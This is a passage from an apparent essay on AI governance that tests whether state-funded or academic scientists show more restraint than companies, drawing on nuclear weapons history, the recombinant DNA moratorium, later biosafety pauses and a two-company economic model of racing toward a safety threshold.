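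The French refused. Weart, drawing on the French physicists' recollections, gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and the group doubted that everyone would honour a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. They expected copies to reach Germany anyway. They also feared that others would publish first, and that without the credit they would struggle to raise money for developing nuclear power. A press release had wrongly suggested that Americans had already announced their discovery. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official 1945 account, Smyth blames a single letter that appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

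On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany who had read it alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

This is poor evidence for premise 2. Joliot-Curie's group had no shareholders, but its rivals and its need for funds gave it reasons to publish. Fermi's group at Columbia had agreed to wait, but it released its papers too once the French refused.

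### Why secrecy worked in 1940

Szilard kept trying to limit publication. In February 1940 he finished a paper showing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the *Physical Review* to delay it. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard knew that withholding work hurt people early in their careers, so he suggested to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's new uranium committee, that physicists who were not yet established should receive extra salary for not publishing. The committee did nothing about secrecy. At its April meeting, an admiral suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

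Two results from that spring were especially sensitive. Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Graphite, a form of carbon, could therefore serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he withheld it when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. At Princeton, Louis Turner worked out that a reactor could produce a new element, later called plutonium, which would also undergo fission. Turner agreed to delay his paper.

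But in June the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley on the element that decays into plutonium. Its authors had not seen the connection with bombs, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was by then setting up a review system through the National Research Council, a body of scientists. Editors sent Breit any doubtful paper, he circulated it to a small committee, and the committee advised whether to print it. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American journals published on fission. Weart says the government took no part, although Smyth's list of members includes Briggs, who also directed the federal Bureau of Standards.

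Several things had changed since 1939. France was falling, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, who said he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, now felt that America was "essentially on a war basis". The European belligerents had stopped publishing on fission, so an American who waited was less likely to lose credit for a discovery to researchers in Paris. A few editors handled nearly all the important papers, which made the plan easy to apply. Breit also promised that the papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Recognition might still come years late, but the plan made restraint much less of a sacrifice.

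### What the secrecy achieved

Weart thinks withholding the carbon measurement may have changed the course of the war. German scientists measured carbon's absorption themselves, got it wrong and gave up on graphite. They relied instead on heavy water, a rare form of water, but never obtained enough of it, partly because the Allies sabotaged the Norwegian plant that made it.

Ord is less sure. Soviet scientists published accurate measurements for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed, so they might have missed Fermi's paper too had it been published. German physicists also came up with the idea of a plutonium bomb independently in July 1940, about two months after Turner. And secrecy alerted Soviet scientists, who guessed that America was working on a bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing.

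The physicists wanted secrecy to keep their results from Germany, but they were also trying to speed up the work in the United States. Szilard and Eugene Wigner had enlisted Einstein for the 1939 letter to Roosevelt, and the army and navy supplied $6,000 in February 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000, many of them at universities.

The physicists' secrecy was real restraint, since they gave up credit for their work, but it applied only to publication. A company behaves in much the same way when it hides its methods from competitors while developing its product as fast as it can, though its motive may be very different.

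### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The programme grew after 1942, when the army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project. By Ord's count, it cost $1.83 billion up to August 1945 and employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

In the summer of 1942 Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat more air and set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe later told Horgan that he had done a calculation and found the idea "incredibly unlikely" (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

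Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague later wrote a fuller analysis. A fire of this kind can spread only if

energy gained from fusion > energy lost as radiation

in each new region of air. They exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide with enough energy. Even then the losses were always at least 1.6 times the gains, according to a walk through the physics in *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*. The margin was that narrow only at billions of degrees. A bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, and none had nearly enough energy.

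In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. He had reportedly decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. AI Impacts calculates that such a risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, given the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. Bethe rejected the story in 1976, writing that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

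Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, agrees that nobody could have derived the figure of three in a million from the analysis, which contains no estimate of probability. But Compton never corrected Buck, and Kent infers that Compton did regard that figure as roughly the highest acceptable risk. Bethe's explanation, passed on to Kent in 2000, was that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head". Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

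In the debate about AI, Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, cited the story in a comment on a 2026 petition as a case of people taking a terrible risk because they were in a race. That is unfair to the physicists, who took the danger seriously and had good reasons to dismiss it before the first test. Buck quotes Compton as preferring "the slavery of the Nazis" to a chance of ending mankind, which suggests he was even willing to lose the race.

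The weakness was in the procedure. Ord points out that secrecy ruled out external review and that the scientists wanted the bomb to work. If Buck's account is right, one official decided how much risk to impose on everyone alive. Saunders, who left OpenAI over its decision-making, adds in *Principles for the AGI Race* that most of Congress did not know the project existed.

### Objections from inside the project

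Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. In March 1944 he had what he called a "disagreeable shock" when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its attempt, and he left before Christmas. American officials nearly stopped him from leaving, according to an interview record held by Digital Commonwealth, and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone.

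According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the bomb project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb. Ord cites an estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists worked on the project. The reasons Rotblat (1985) gives for his colleagues staying, in *Leaving the bomb project*, did not depend on commercial investment. Many were scientifically curious about whether their predictions would come true, some hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers.

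Others tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 seven scientists at Compton's laboratory in Chicago, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that if America used the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan, it would lose the world's trust and start an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island. The government put the question to four senior scientists: Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer. They replied that they could devise no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

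Scientists at the Chicago laboratory were divided too. When Compton had 150 of them polled in July, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 15% wanted whatever use was most effective militarily. Only 2% wanted to keep the bomb secret and not use it in the war.

Szilard, who had helped write the Franck Report, tried to reach President Truman directly. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, refused to pass on a memorandum. In July Szilard organised a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had heard the terms of surrender and refused them. Seventy scientists signed the final version, but it never reached Truman. Groves had once wanted to imprison Szilard as a security risk, according to Physics Today (1987), but the Secretary of War stopped him.

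### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

After the war Congress gave control of nuclear work to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. A General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer and made up mostly of scientists, gave the commission technical advice. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether America should respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, and its power has no obvious upper limit.

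All eight members at the October meeting advised against it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the weapon might become an instrument of genocide and that America should never make it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it an evil thing in any light, but wanted to link an American renunciation to a pledge by other countries. The committee also objected that nobody knew how to make the bomb work, and that the effort would use up materials needed for ordinary atomic weapons, which the committee wanted to produce in larger numbers.

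Three of the five commissioners opposed the crash programme as well. Truman overrode them in January 1950, after advisers told him that the Soviet Union could probably build the weapon. *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, 1950), an article published that April, argued against the weapon on moral grounds. Bethe later joined the work, at first hoping to show that such a bomb was impossible. America tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952.

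This is the best nuclear evidence that scientists without a financial stake will advise restraint. The members were offering to give up a weapon that their country might have had first, and their own field would have received much of the money. But they had no veto. A report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, reviewed in *The Scientists, the Statesmen and the Bomb*, concludes that only the people who make such decisions can reliably affect them. The reviewer was not fully convinced, and Szilard's letters and Einstein's signature did help to start the American programme. Officials listened more readily to scientists who proposed building a weapon than to those who advised against it.

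### Harm under state control

In 1994 President Clinton appointed an advisory committee to investigate experiments in which government-funded researchers had exposed people to radiation. Its 1995 report identified nearly 4,000 experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses that were unlikely to injure anyone. In some of the worst cases, doctors injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947. The purpose was to measure how fast the body gets rid of plutonium, so that the Manhattan Project could protect its workers. With one possible exception, the patients were not told that they were part of an experiment that would not benefit them.

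Seventeen of the eighteen injections took place at university hospitals in Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco. The doctors there were academics paid by the state, whom premise 2 expects to be careful. The committee also found that officials kept such experiments secret after the war partly to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. If the patients had been able to find out what had been done, the fear of being sued might have made officials ask permission instead.

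The Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954 did harm through a miscalculation. The predicted yield was 5 megatons according to Ord and 6 according to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, which reacted in the explosion and added a great deal of energy. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that the designers' model left out this contribution.

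Fallout reached inhabited islands, and the American authorities took about two days to evacuate the people of Rongelap, many of whom developed radiation sickness. The fallout also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The United States later paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability.

Ord uses the Bravo test to question the earlier reassurance about the atmosphere. The bomb's designers had spent much longer on the yield calculation and knew more about fusion by then, yet they were wrong by a factor of three. The comparison is limited because the analysis of the atmosphere deliberately assumed the worst at each step, whereas the yield prediction did not. It still suggests that a programme should not rely on its own experts alone when the stakes are that high.

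### Why private companies hesitated

Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors in 1954. The government was eager for them to do so, but the companies worried about accidents. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor, which it described as extremely unlikely, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million for each reactor. Manufacturers told Congress they would have to leave the field unless it limited their liability.

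The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave companies the liability protection they wanted. Reactor operators had to buy $60 million of private insurance, the government promised up to $500 million more, and total claims were capped at the combined $560 million. This was 8% of the worst-case damage, so victims would have borne the rest unless Congress chose to help them. Operators paid little more than their insurance premiums. Some companies had begun planning or building reactors before the act, but they were counting on protection before they ran them. Nuclear power faced another obstacle because it could not yet compete with coal, so the government also paid for research and subsidised fuel.

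Companies had behaved similarly during the war. DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium plant for the Manhattan Project, took a fee of one dollar above its costs and insisted that the government accept liability for any accident.

The companies' hesitation shows that commercial funding does not always produce haste. Limited liability did little to reassure Westinghouse and General Electric, because a single accident could have destroyed their large, profitable businesses. As in the earlier release example, they had more reason to wait than a small company would. The insurers, who would have paid from their own funds, were even more cautious. In 1956, while the companies held back, some members of Congress proposed that the government build large reactors itself.

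The companies' caution was narrow, because they were protecting their own assets. The state wanted nuclear power, and its act reassured the companies without making any reactor safer. It also left them with less reason to worry about the largest accidents. A law that makes AI companies pay for accidents might therefore produce some of the restraint that critics expect only from non-commercial researchers, if the companies are rich enough to pay and the government does not exempt them.

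The nuclear case supports premise 2 as a claim about scientists, but not as a claim about state funding. Scientists with no money at stake did object, and some suffered for it. Their objections had the most effect in 1940, when they still owned their results and could decide not to publish them. Once the government owned the work, they could only advise or resign, and the programme continued without those who resigned.

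## Genetic engineering: the moratorium and the arrival of companies

Genetic engineering is a better test of premise 2 than the bomb. University biologists called a moratorium in 1974, and Genentech, the first company built on the new technique, opened in 1976. Within a year, academic and commercial groups were competing to put the same human gene into the same species of bacterium.

### The experiment that Berg put off

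Janet Mertz joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford as a graduate student in December 1970. She planned to take DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and join it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide. She would then grow the combined molecule in *E. coli*. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course in Cold Spring Harbor, New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so a strain that escaped might carry a cancer-causing gene into the population.

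Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted colleagues, and some thought biologists should learn more before going further. He postponed the experiment before the end of the year. Mertz gave up more. In 1972 she and Ronald Davis found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves sticky ends on the DNA it cuts, which made it easy to join DNA from different sources. She had the molecules ready and might have become the first person to clone a gene, which means getting bacteria to copy it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that she told a scientific meeting that August that she had sterilised them instead.

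Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, then used EcoRI with Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They used bacterial plasmids, which raised fewer fears than a tumour virus, and had cloned genes by March 1973. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, joined them to clone frog DNA and did not tell Berg until they had finished. Yi argues that the pause in Berg's laboratory gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity. Nobody involved had a company yet, but the researchers who waited still lost the credit to Cohen and Boyer.

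### A moratorium and a patent application

Boyer described the method at a conference in June 1973, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy put Berg in charge of a committee. Its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. The first kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. For other animal DNA, the letter advised only care. The committee acknowledged that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

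Boyer and Cohen both signed the letter calling for the moratorium. A month before it was published, Cohen had filed an invention disclosure with Stanford's licensing office, and in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique. Cohen said that he would not profit personally, and that any money from publicly funded work should go to the university instead of private businesses. Two of his co-authors, Morrow and Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims to the invention, and Morrow asked how anyone could patent work that the NIH had mostly paid for.

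Two weeks before the Asilomar meeting, a Stanford administrator reported on talks with the university's biochemists about how it looked to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". They considered dropping the application, but Stanford kept it. The licensing manager had suggested that a patent could help prevent misuse, but conceded that safety depended mainly on scientists' restraint.

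So academic biologists did have a commercial interest during the moratorium, contrary to the usual account. The moratorium still held. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan found no known violation. But the patent gave researchers little reason to break the moratorium, since Stanford could apply without anyone doing a forbidden experiment.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

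The biologists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. The organisers kept the genetic engineering of humans and military uses off the agenda, and did not invite Ethan Signer, a biologist who had proposed discussing the social consequences. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained that scientists and their institutions might have to pay if their experiments hurt anyone. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that the talk scared the audience. The next day they voted overwhelmingly to let most work resume under graded precautions. Cohen, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against.

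The NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines in mid-1976. The guidelines set levels of laboratory containment from P1, which required ordinary good practice, to P4, the kind built for the deadliest germs. They also called for weakened strains of bacteria. The required level depended largely on where the DNA came from. DNA from animals and people required a high level because it might contain hidden viruses, including ones that cause cancer. Some experiments remained forbidden.

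The guidelines had force because the NIH paid for most of the research. A scientist who ignored them could lose a grant without any court action or new law. They therefore did not bind companies funded by investors. Critics pointed out this gap at a public hearing before the guidelines appeared. Over the following years, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

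### The race to make human insulin

People with diabetes at the time injected insulin from animals, which often caused allergic reactions. Bacteria carrying the human gene could make human insulin instead. Three groups led the race to make it: one at UCSF under Howard Goodman and William Rutter, one at Harvard under Walter Gilbert, and Genentech, which Boyer had founded with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist.

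The UCSF group started with the rat gene, for which the rules were less strict, but still broke them by using a new plasmid called pBR322 before it was certified. An NIH committee had approved the plasmid in January 1977, but nobody could use it until the NIH director had certified it. Axel Ullrich, who had arrived from Germany six months earlier, heard about the approval by telephone through Boyer's laboratory and apparently did not know that approval and certification were different. Peter Seeburg, another young researcher at UCSF, made the same mistake with a different gene.

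The group learned of the error at a laboratory meeting on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria for about a month, long enough to confirm that they had cloned the insulin gene, the first gene anyone had cloned from a mammal. After Rutter spoke to the NIH's deputy director, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He repeated the work with a plasmid certified on 18 April, and Rutter and Goodman announced the result on 23 May without mentioning the breach. *Science* revealed the breach in September.

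Other scientists found the speed of the second attempt suspicious, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977), which noted that a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. The doubts came up again when the university sued the drug company Eli Lilly over its insulin patents. In 1995 a trial judge questioned the findings of the earlier investigations and held two patents unenforceable because of the university's conduct. The Federal Circuit reversed the ruling on unenforceability in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997). It still found the claims in one patent invalid, because the university had described the rat gene but claimed the human one.

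The first breach was a mistake, but the weeks of work after 4 February are hard to excuse as one. The danger was small, and Cook-Deegan notes that pBR322 turned out to be safer than the plasmid that replaced it. David Martin, a UCSF microbiologist, blamed "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab", and the university did apply for a patent that May. But scientific rivalry alone would probably have led to the breaches. An observer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists racing to clone the gene "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

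At Harvard, the main obstacle to recombinant DNA research was the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose council imposed a three-month moratorium on all such work in the summer of 1976. The council then adopted an ordinance that was stricter than the NIH's rules and banned P4 research altogether. Harvard had not finished its P3 laboratory, so its biologists had to borrow space at MIT or travel further. Gilbert needed a P4 laboratory to work with human DNA and found one at Porton Down, the British centre for research on biological warfare. According to Yi, the work there got no further than rat genes. By then Gilbert had helped found a company, Biogen, and Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, says he arranged the visit through its connections.

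Genentech spent $100,000 from the venture firm Kleiner-Perkins on insulin work in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF. The money was private, but the university depended on federal grants. Boyer had seen how a breach could damage a project, and he did not want to work in a P4 facility. In February 1977 he approached Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, who could build DNA from chemicals, at the City of Hope, a hospital near Los Angeles.

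Insulin suited this method because it is small. It has two chains, of 21 and 30 amino acids, and a gene uses three chemical letters for each amino acid, so their genes needed only 63 and 90 letters, plus a few start and stop signals. The guidelines dealt with DNA cut from living cells, which might bring unknown genes along with the wanted one. A gene assembled letter by letter contained only what the chemists had put there, so the strict rules for human DNA did not apply to it. Riggs later said that the controversy over recombinant DNA "actually influenced a change in the plan".

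The scientists first tried the method on a smaller hormone and announced success in December 1977. In September 1978 they made human insulin, and Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech. Yi thinks the race might have ended differently without Asilomar.

Genentech avoided the strictest rules by removing the hazard that had prompted them, as a regulator would hope. It is harder to credit the company with restraint, because Boyer chose the synthetic gene to avoid the rules on natural DNA and the P4 laboratory they would have required. The comparison between academic and commercial science is also complicated, because Boyer was a professor with a company, Gilbert soon became another, and UCSF was a public university that stood to gain a patent.

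### How far companies followed the rules

Cook-Deegan found that privately funded researchers voluntarily followed guidelines that did not bind them, though many people had expected companies to ignore the guidelines. Grace says that companies apparently always complied, and more rigorously than most academic institutions, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid trouble.

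The two known violations of the guidelines both came from universities. One was the UCSF case. In the other, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the guidelines in 1980 by putting recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. A third academic, Charles Thomas of Harvard, thought the dangers imaginary but kept to the rules. His grants for recombinant DNA work were on hold for five months while investigators looked into a missing document, and they cleared him.

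This record is somewhat biased in favor of companies. Thomas's case came to light because an environmental group used the Freedom of Information Act to search the NIH's files, and journalists and senators could demand answers from a public university. Companies had no such files at the NIH, so their breaches were less likely to come out. Grace's "apparently" is therefore an important qualification.

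Scheffler's study of where companies opened their laboratories gives a more mixed picture. Californian firms looked for lenient towns. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco, partly because people were protesting against genetic engineering in Berkeley. Cetus, a Berkeley firm, put its laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed, hoping nobody would enforce them.

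Companies around Boston came to prefer strict rules to uncertain ones. Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and in 1980 it found that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its ordinance. The company helped the city write a new one. It agreed to sterilise its waste and pay for inspections and health monitoring, but resisted applying for a new permit each year because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules. Some 200 residents came to question the plan, the city would not issue a permit, and the company eventually moved to Cambridge.

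Biogen had accepted costly precautions because a city had the power to shut it out, but it still made mistakes. In June 1982 a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president had to take samples from the sewers himself. Judged by what the company gave up, the precautions were real restraint, though much of it was imposed.

### Why the halt was easy

The moratorium was more limited than its reputation suggests, lasting seven months and covering two kinds of experiment. The committee kept the list short partly so that others would accept it. The scientists expected to return to work once they had agreed on precautions. Martin Rees, a British astronomer who writes about catastrophic risk, thinks the small size of the field helped, and suspects that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make such an agreement harder today.

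The participants also had selfish reasons to be careful, as they feared lawsuits and wanted to keep Congress out of their laboratories. But some resisted precautions for reasons unrelated to money or fame. At an earlier Asilomar meeting on tumour viruses in 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that even if five or ten people died, this "might be a small price" for the lives that cancer research would save. Others thought their own work was harmless. Berg, Watson and another organiser, Maxine Singer, noticed that scientists tended to worry about everyone's experiments except their own, and Pollack admitted that he might have done the same.

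Most of those involved came to believe they had overestimated the risk. Watson changed his mind soon after signing the letter. The NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978, and by 2015 those rules placed few limits on the research. Biologists learned that DNA moves between species in nature more often than they had thought, which made their own combinations seem less strange. Berg told the magazine Distillations that the halt was right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would say if he had to decide again.

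Later evidence does not make the original caution unreasonable, because nobody had it in 1974. Blood tests in 1973 had shown that everyone in Berg's laboratory had been exposed to SV40, though none of them fell ill. The biologists would have faced a harder decision if the tests of the 1970s had confirmed the danger. They would have had to give up a promising technique permanently, despite drug companies' interest in it and the prospect of Nobel prizes. Cook-Deegan doubts that scientists would have followed more burdensome or less flexible guidelines so well.

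### Dangerous biology with public money

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the convention, which governments organised. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, was secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history.

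Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists bred strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics, which is very close to the first kind of experiment that scientists had asked colleagues worldwide to defer in the 1974 letter. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the military cause only in 1992. The programme had no investors. The state wanted weapons and kept the work secret, so neither foreign scientists nor the people living near the laboratory could object.

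Academic scientists have also taken large risks in the open. In 2011 two NIH-funded groups, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so, because the answer would help others watch for dangerous changes in the virus. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape or someone might copy it.

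An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out details, then supported publication after the authors revised the papers. Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt, which they extended to a year. As in 1974, the scientists most involved agreed to wait and then resumed the work, but this time they had already done the experiments that caused the alarm.

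The American government went further in October 2014, after several accidents at its own laboratories. It paused new funding for experiments likely to make flu or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous or easier to catch. The pause lasted until December 2017, when officials replaced it with case-by-case review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous work of this kind until a new policy was ready. As in 1976, the government relied on its control of federal funding and could only ask privately funded laboratories to join in.

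Withholding public money can make risky work harder to monitor. For most of the time since the mid-1970s, the American government has refused to fund research on human embryos, and the work moved to private clinics. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1988 that by withholding funds, the government had given up its most direct way to influence the field.

### Embryo editing and mirror bacteria

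That warning matters for heritable editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations may inherit. When the gene-editing tool CRISPR made this look practical, biologists again followed the pattern of the 1970s. Eighteen of them, including Berg, wrote to *Science* in 2015 to call for open discussion, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*. The organisers of an international meeting that December said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed.

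A single researcher broke the informal understanding among thousands of scientists. In November 2018 He Jiankui, who worked at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. He had founded companies, but he does not seem to have been selling embryo editing, and he presented the births as a scientific first. Colleagues around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

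Companies have since entered the field. In 2025 a Californian start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Its backers included the heads of OpenAI and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It promised not to proceed unless the research showed that editing was safe. Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Cetus had moved only to the next town, but the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked at places with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates.

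In May 2025, by contrast, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry body, joined two scientific societies in calling for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Its members mostly develop treatments for people already born, so they would give up little, and a scandal over edited babies could hurt their business. Their self-interest favours restraint, much as the fear of legislation did at Asilomar.

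Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, for example, while mirror bacteria would use right-handed ones. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria, and the viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create such organisms unless strong evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders should not support attempts to do so.

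Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, for example, had received public money for early work on them and gave that work up. This restraint came unusually early, since the 38 thought the first mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. They would still allow research on single mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and which companies hope to use as long-lasting drugs. Mertz had destroyed her molecules a few months before others succeeded with the same technique, but Adamala had no rival that close to success, and no company had a mirror bacterium to sell.

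## Whether profit or competition weakens restraint

According to premise 3, whether developers hold back depends on who funds them, and competition matters little. The nuclear and biological histories cannot settle this, because nearly all of them involved rivalry. Physicists feared a German bomb, and biologists at universities and Genentech raced to clone the insulin gene. A better test compares developers who have a profit motive but no rival with developers who have a rival but no profit motive.

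| Who develops the technology | If profit does the damage | If competition does the damage |
|---|---|---|
| One company with a monopoly | Haste | Restraint |
| Rival companies | Haste | Haste |
| One state programme without a rival | Restraint | Restraint |
| Rival states | Restraint | Haste |

The companies building frontier AI seek profit and compete with each other, so either motive could explain their haste equally well. A state programme with no rival has neither motive, so it does not help distinguish the two explanations, although neither easily explains why the Manhattan Project continued after Germany had dropped out of the race. Monopolies, which seek profit without rivals, and states that compete without seeking profit provide better evidence.

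### Two companies and a safety threshold

No company has a monopoly on frontier AI, so evidence about how a monopoly would behave has to come from theory. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

In the model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. While the more capable company stays at or below the threshold, no disaster can happen. Once that company goes above it, a disaster may strike at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

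A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together.

Suppose the companies start level with each other and with the threshold, and that above the threshold the risk of disaster is a constant λ a year. If both race, their profits grow by α − β a year until disaster strikes. If both keep pace with the threshold, profits grow more slowly, by g(α − β), but in complete safety. With a discount rate of r, each company is worth the following multiple of its current yearly profit:

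pacing: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

racing: 1 / [r + λ − (α − β)]

The risk λ appears next to the discount rate because a profit that may never arrive is worth less today, just as a distant one is. Pacing is worth more whenever

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by keeping to the safe speed. If safety advances at half the companies' top speed (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.10, this is 0.5 × 0.10, or 5% a year. If the left-hand side is below that, both companies would prefer to race even if they trusted each other completely.

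A 5% risk each year amounts to a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. The companies accept this much risk because they consider only the profits they themselves would lose, which is the complaint in premise 1.

The model does not include a monopoly, but the same arithmetic applies to one. If capability raises a monopolist's profit at rate m, the monopolist will pace once λ, the annual risk of disaster, exceeds (1 − g)m. With m at 0.10, it would pace if the risk were above 5% a year, without needing a promise from anyone. At 4% a year, it would race even without rivals and accept a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. The right value of m is uncertain. A monopolist has no rivals to win customers from, which lowers m, but it also loses none of its gains to rivals' progress, which raises m.

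So a monopoly would show some of the restraint that opponents of premise 3 expect, but only where the owners' own losses justified it.

### Why companies race when pacing would pay more

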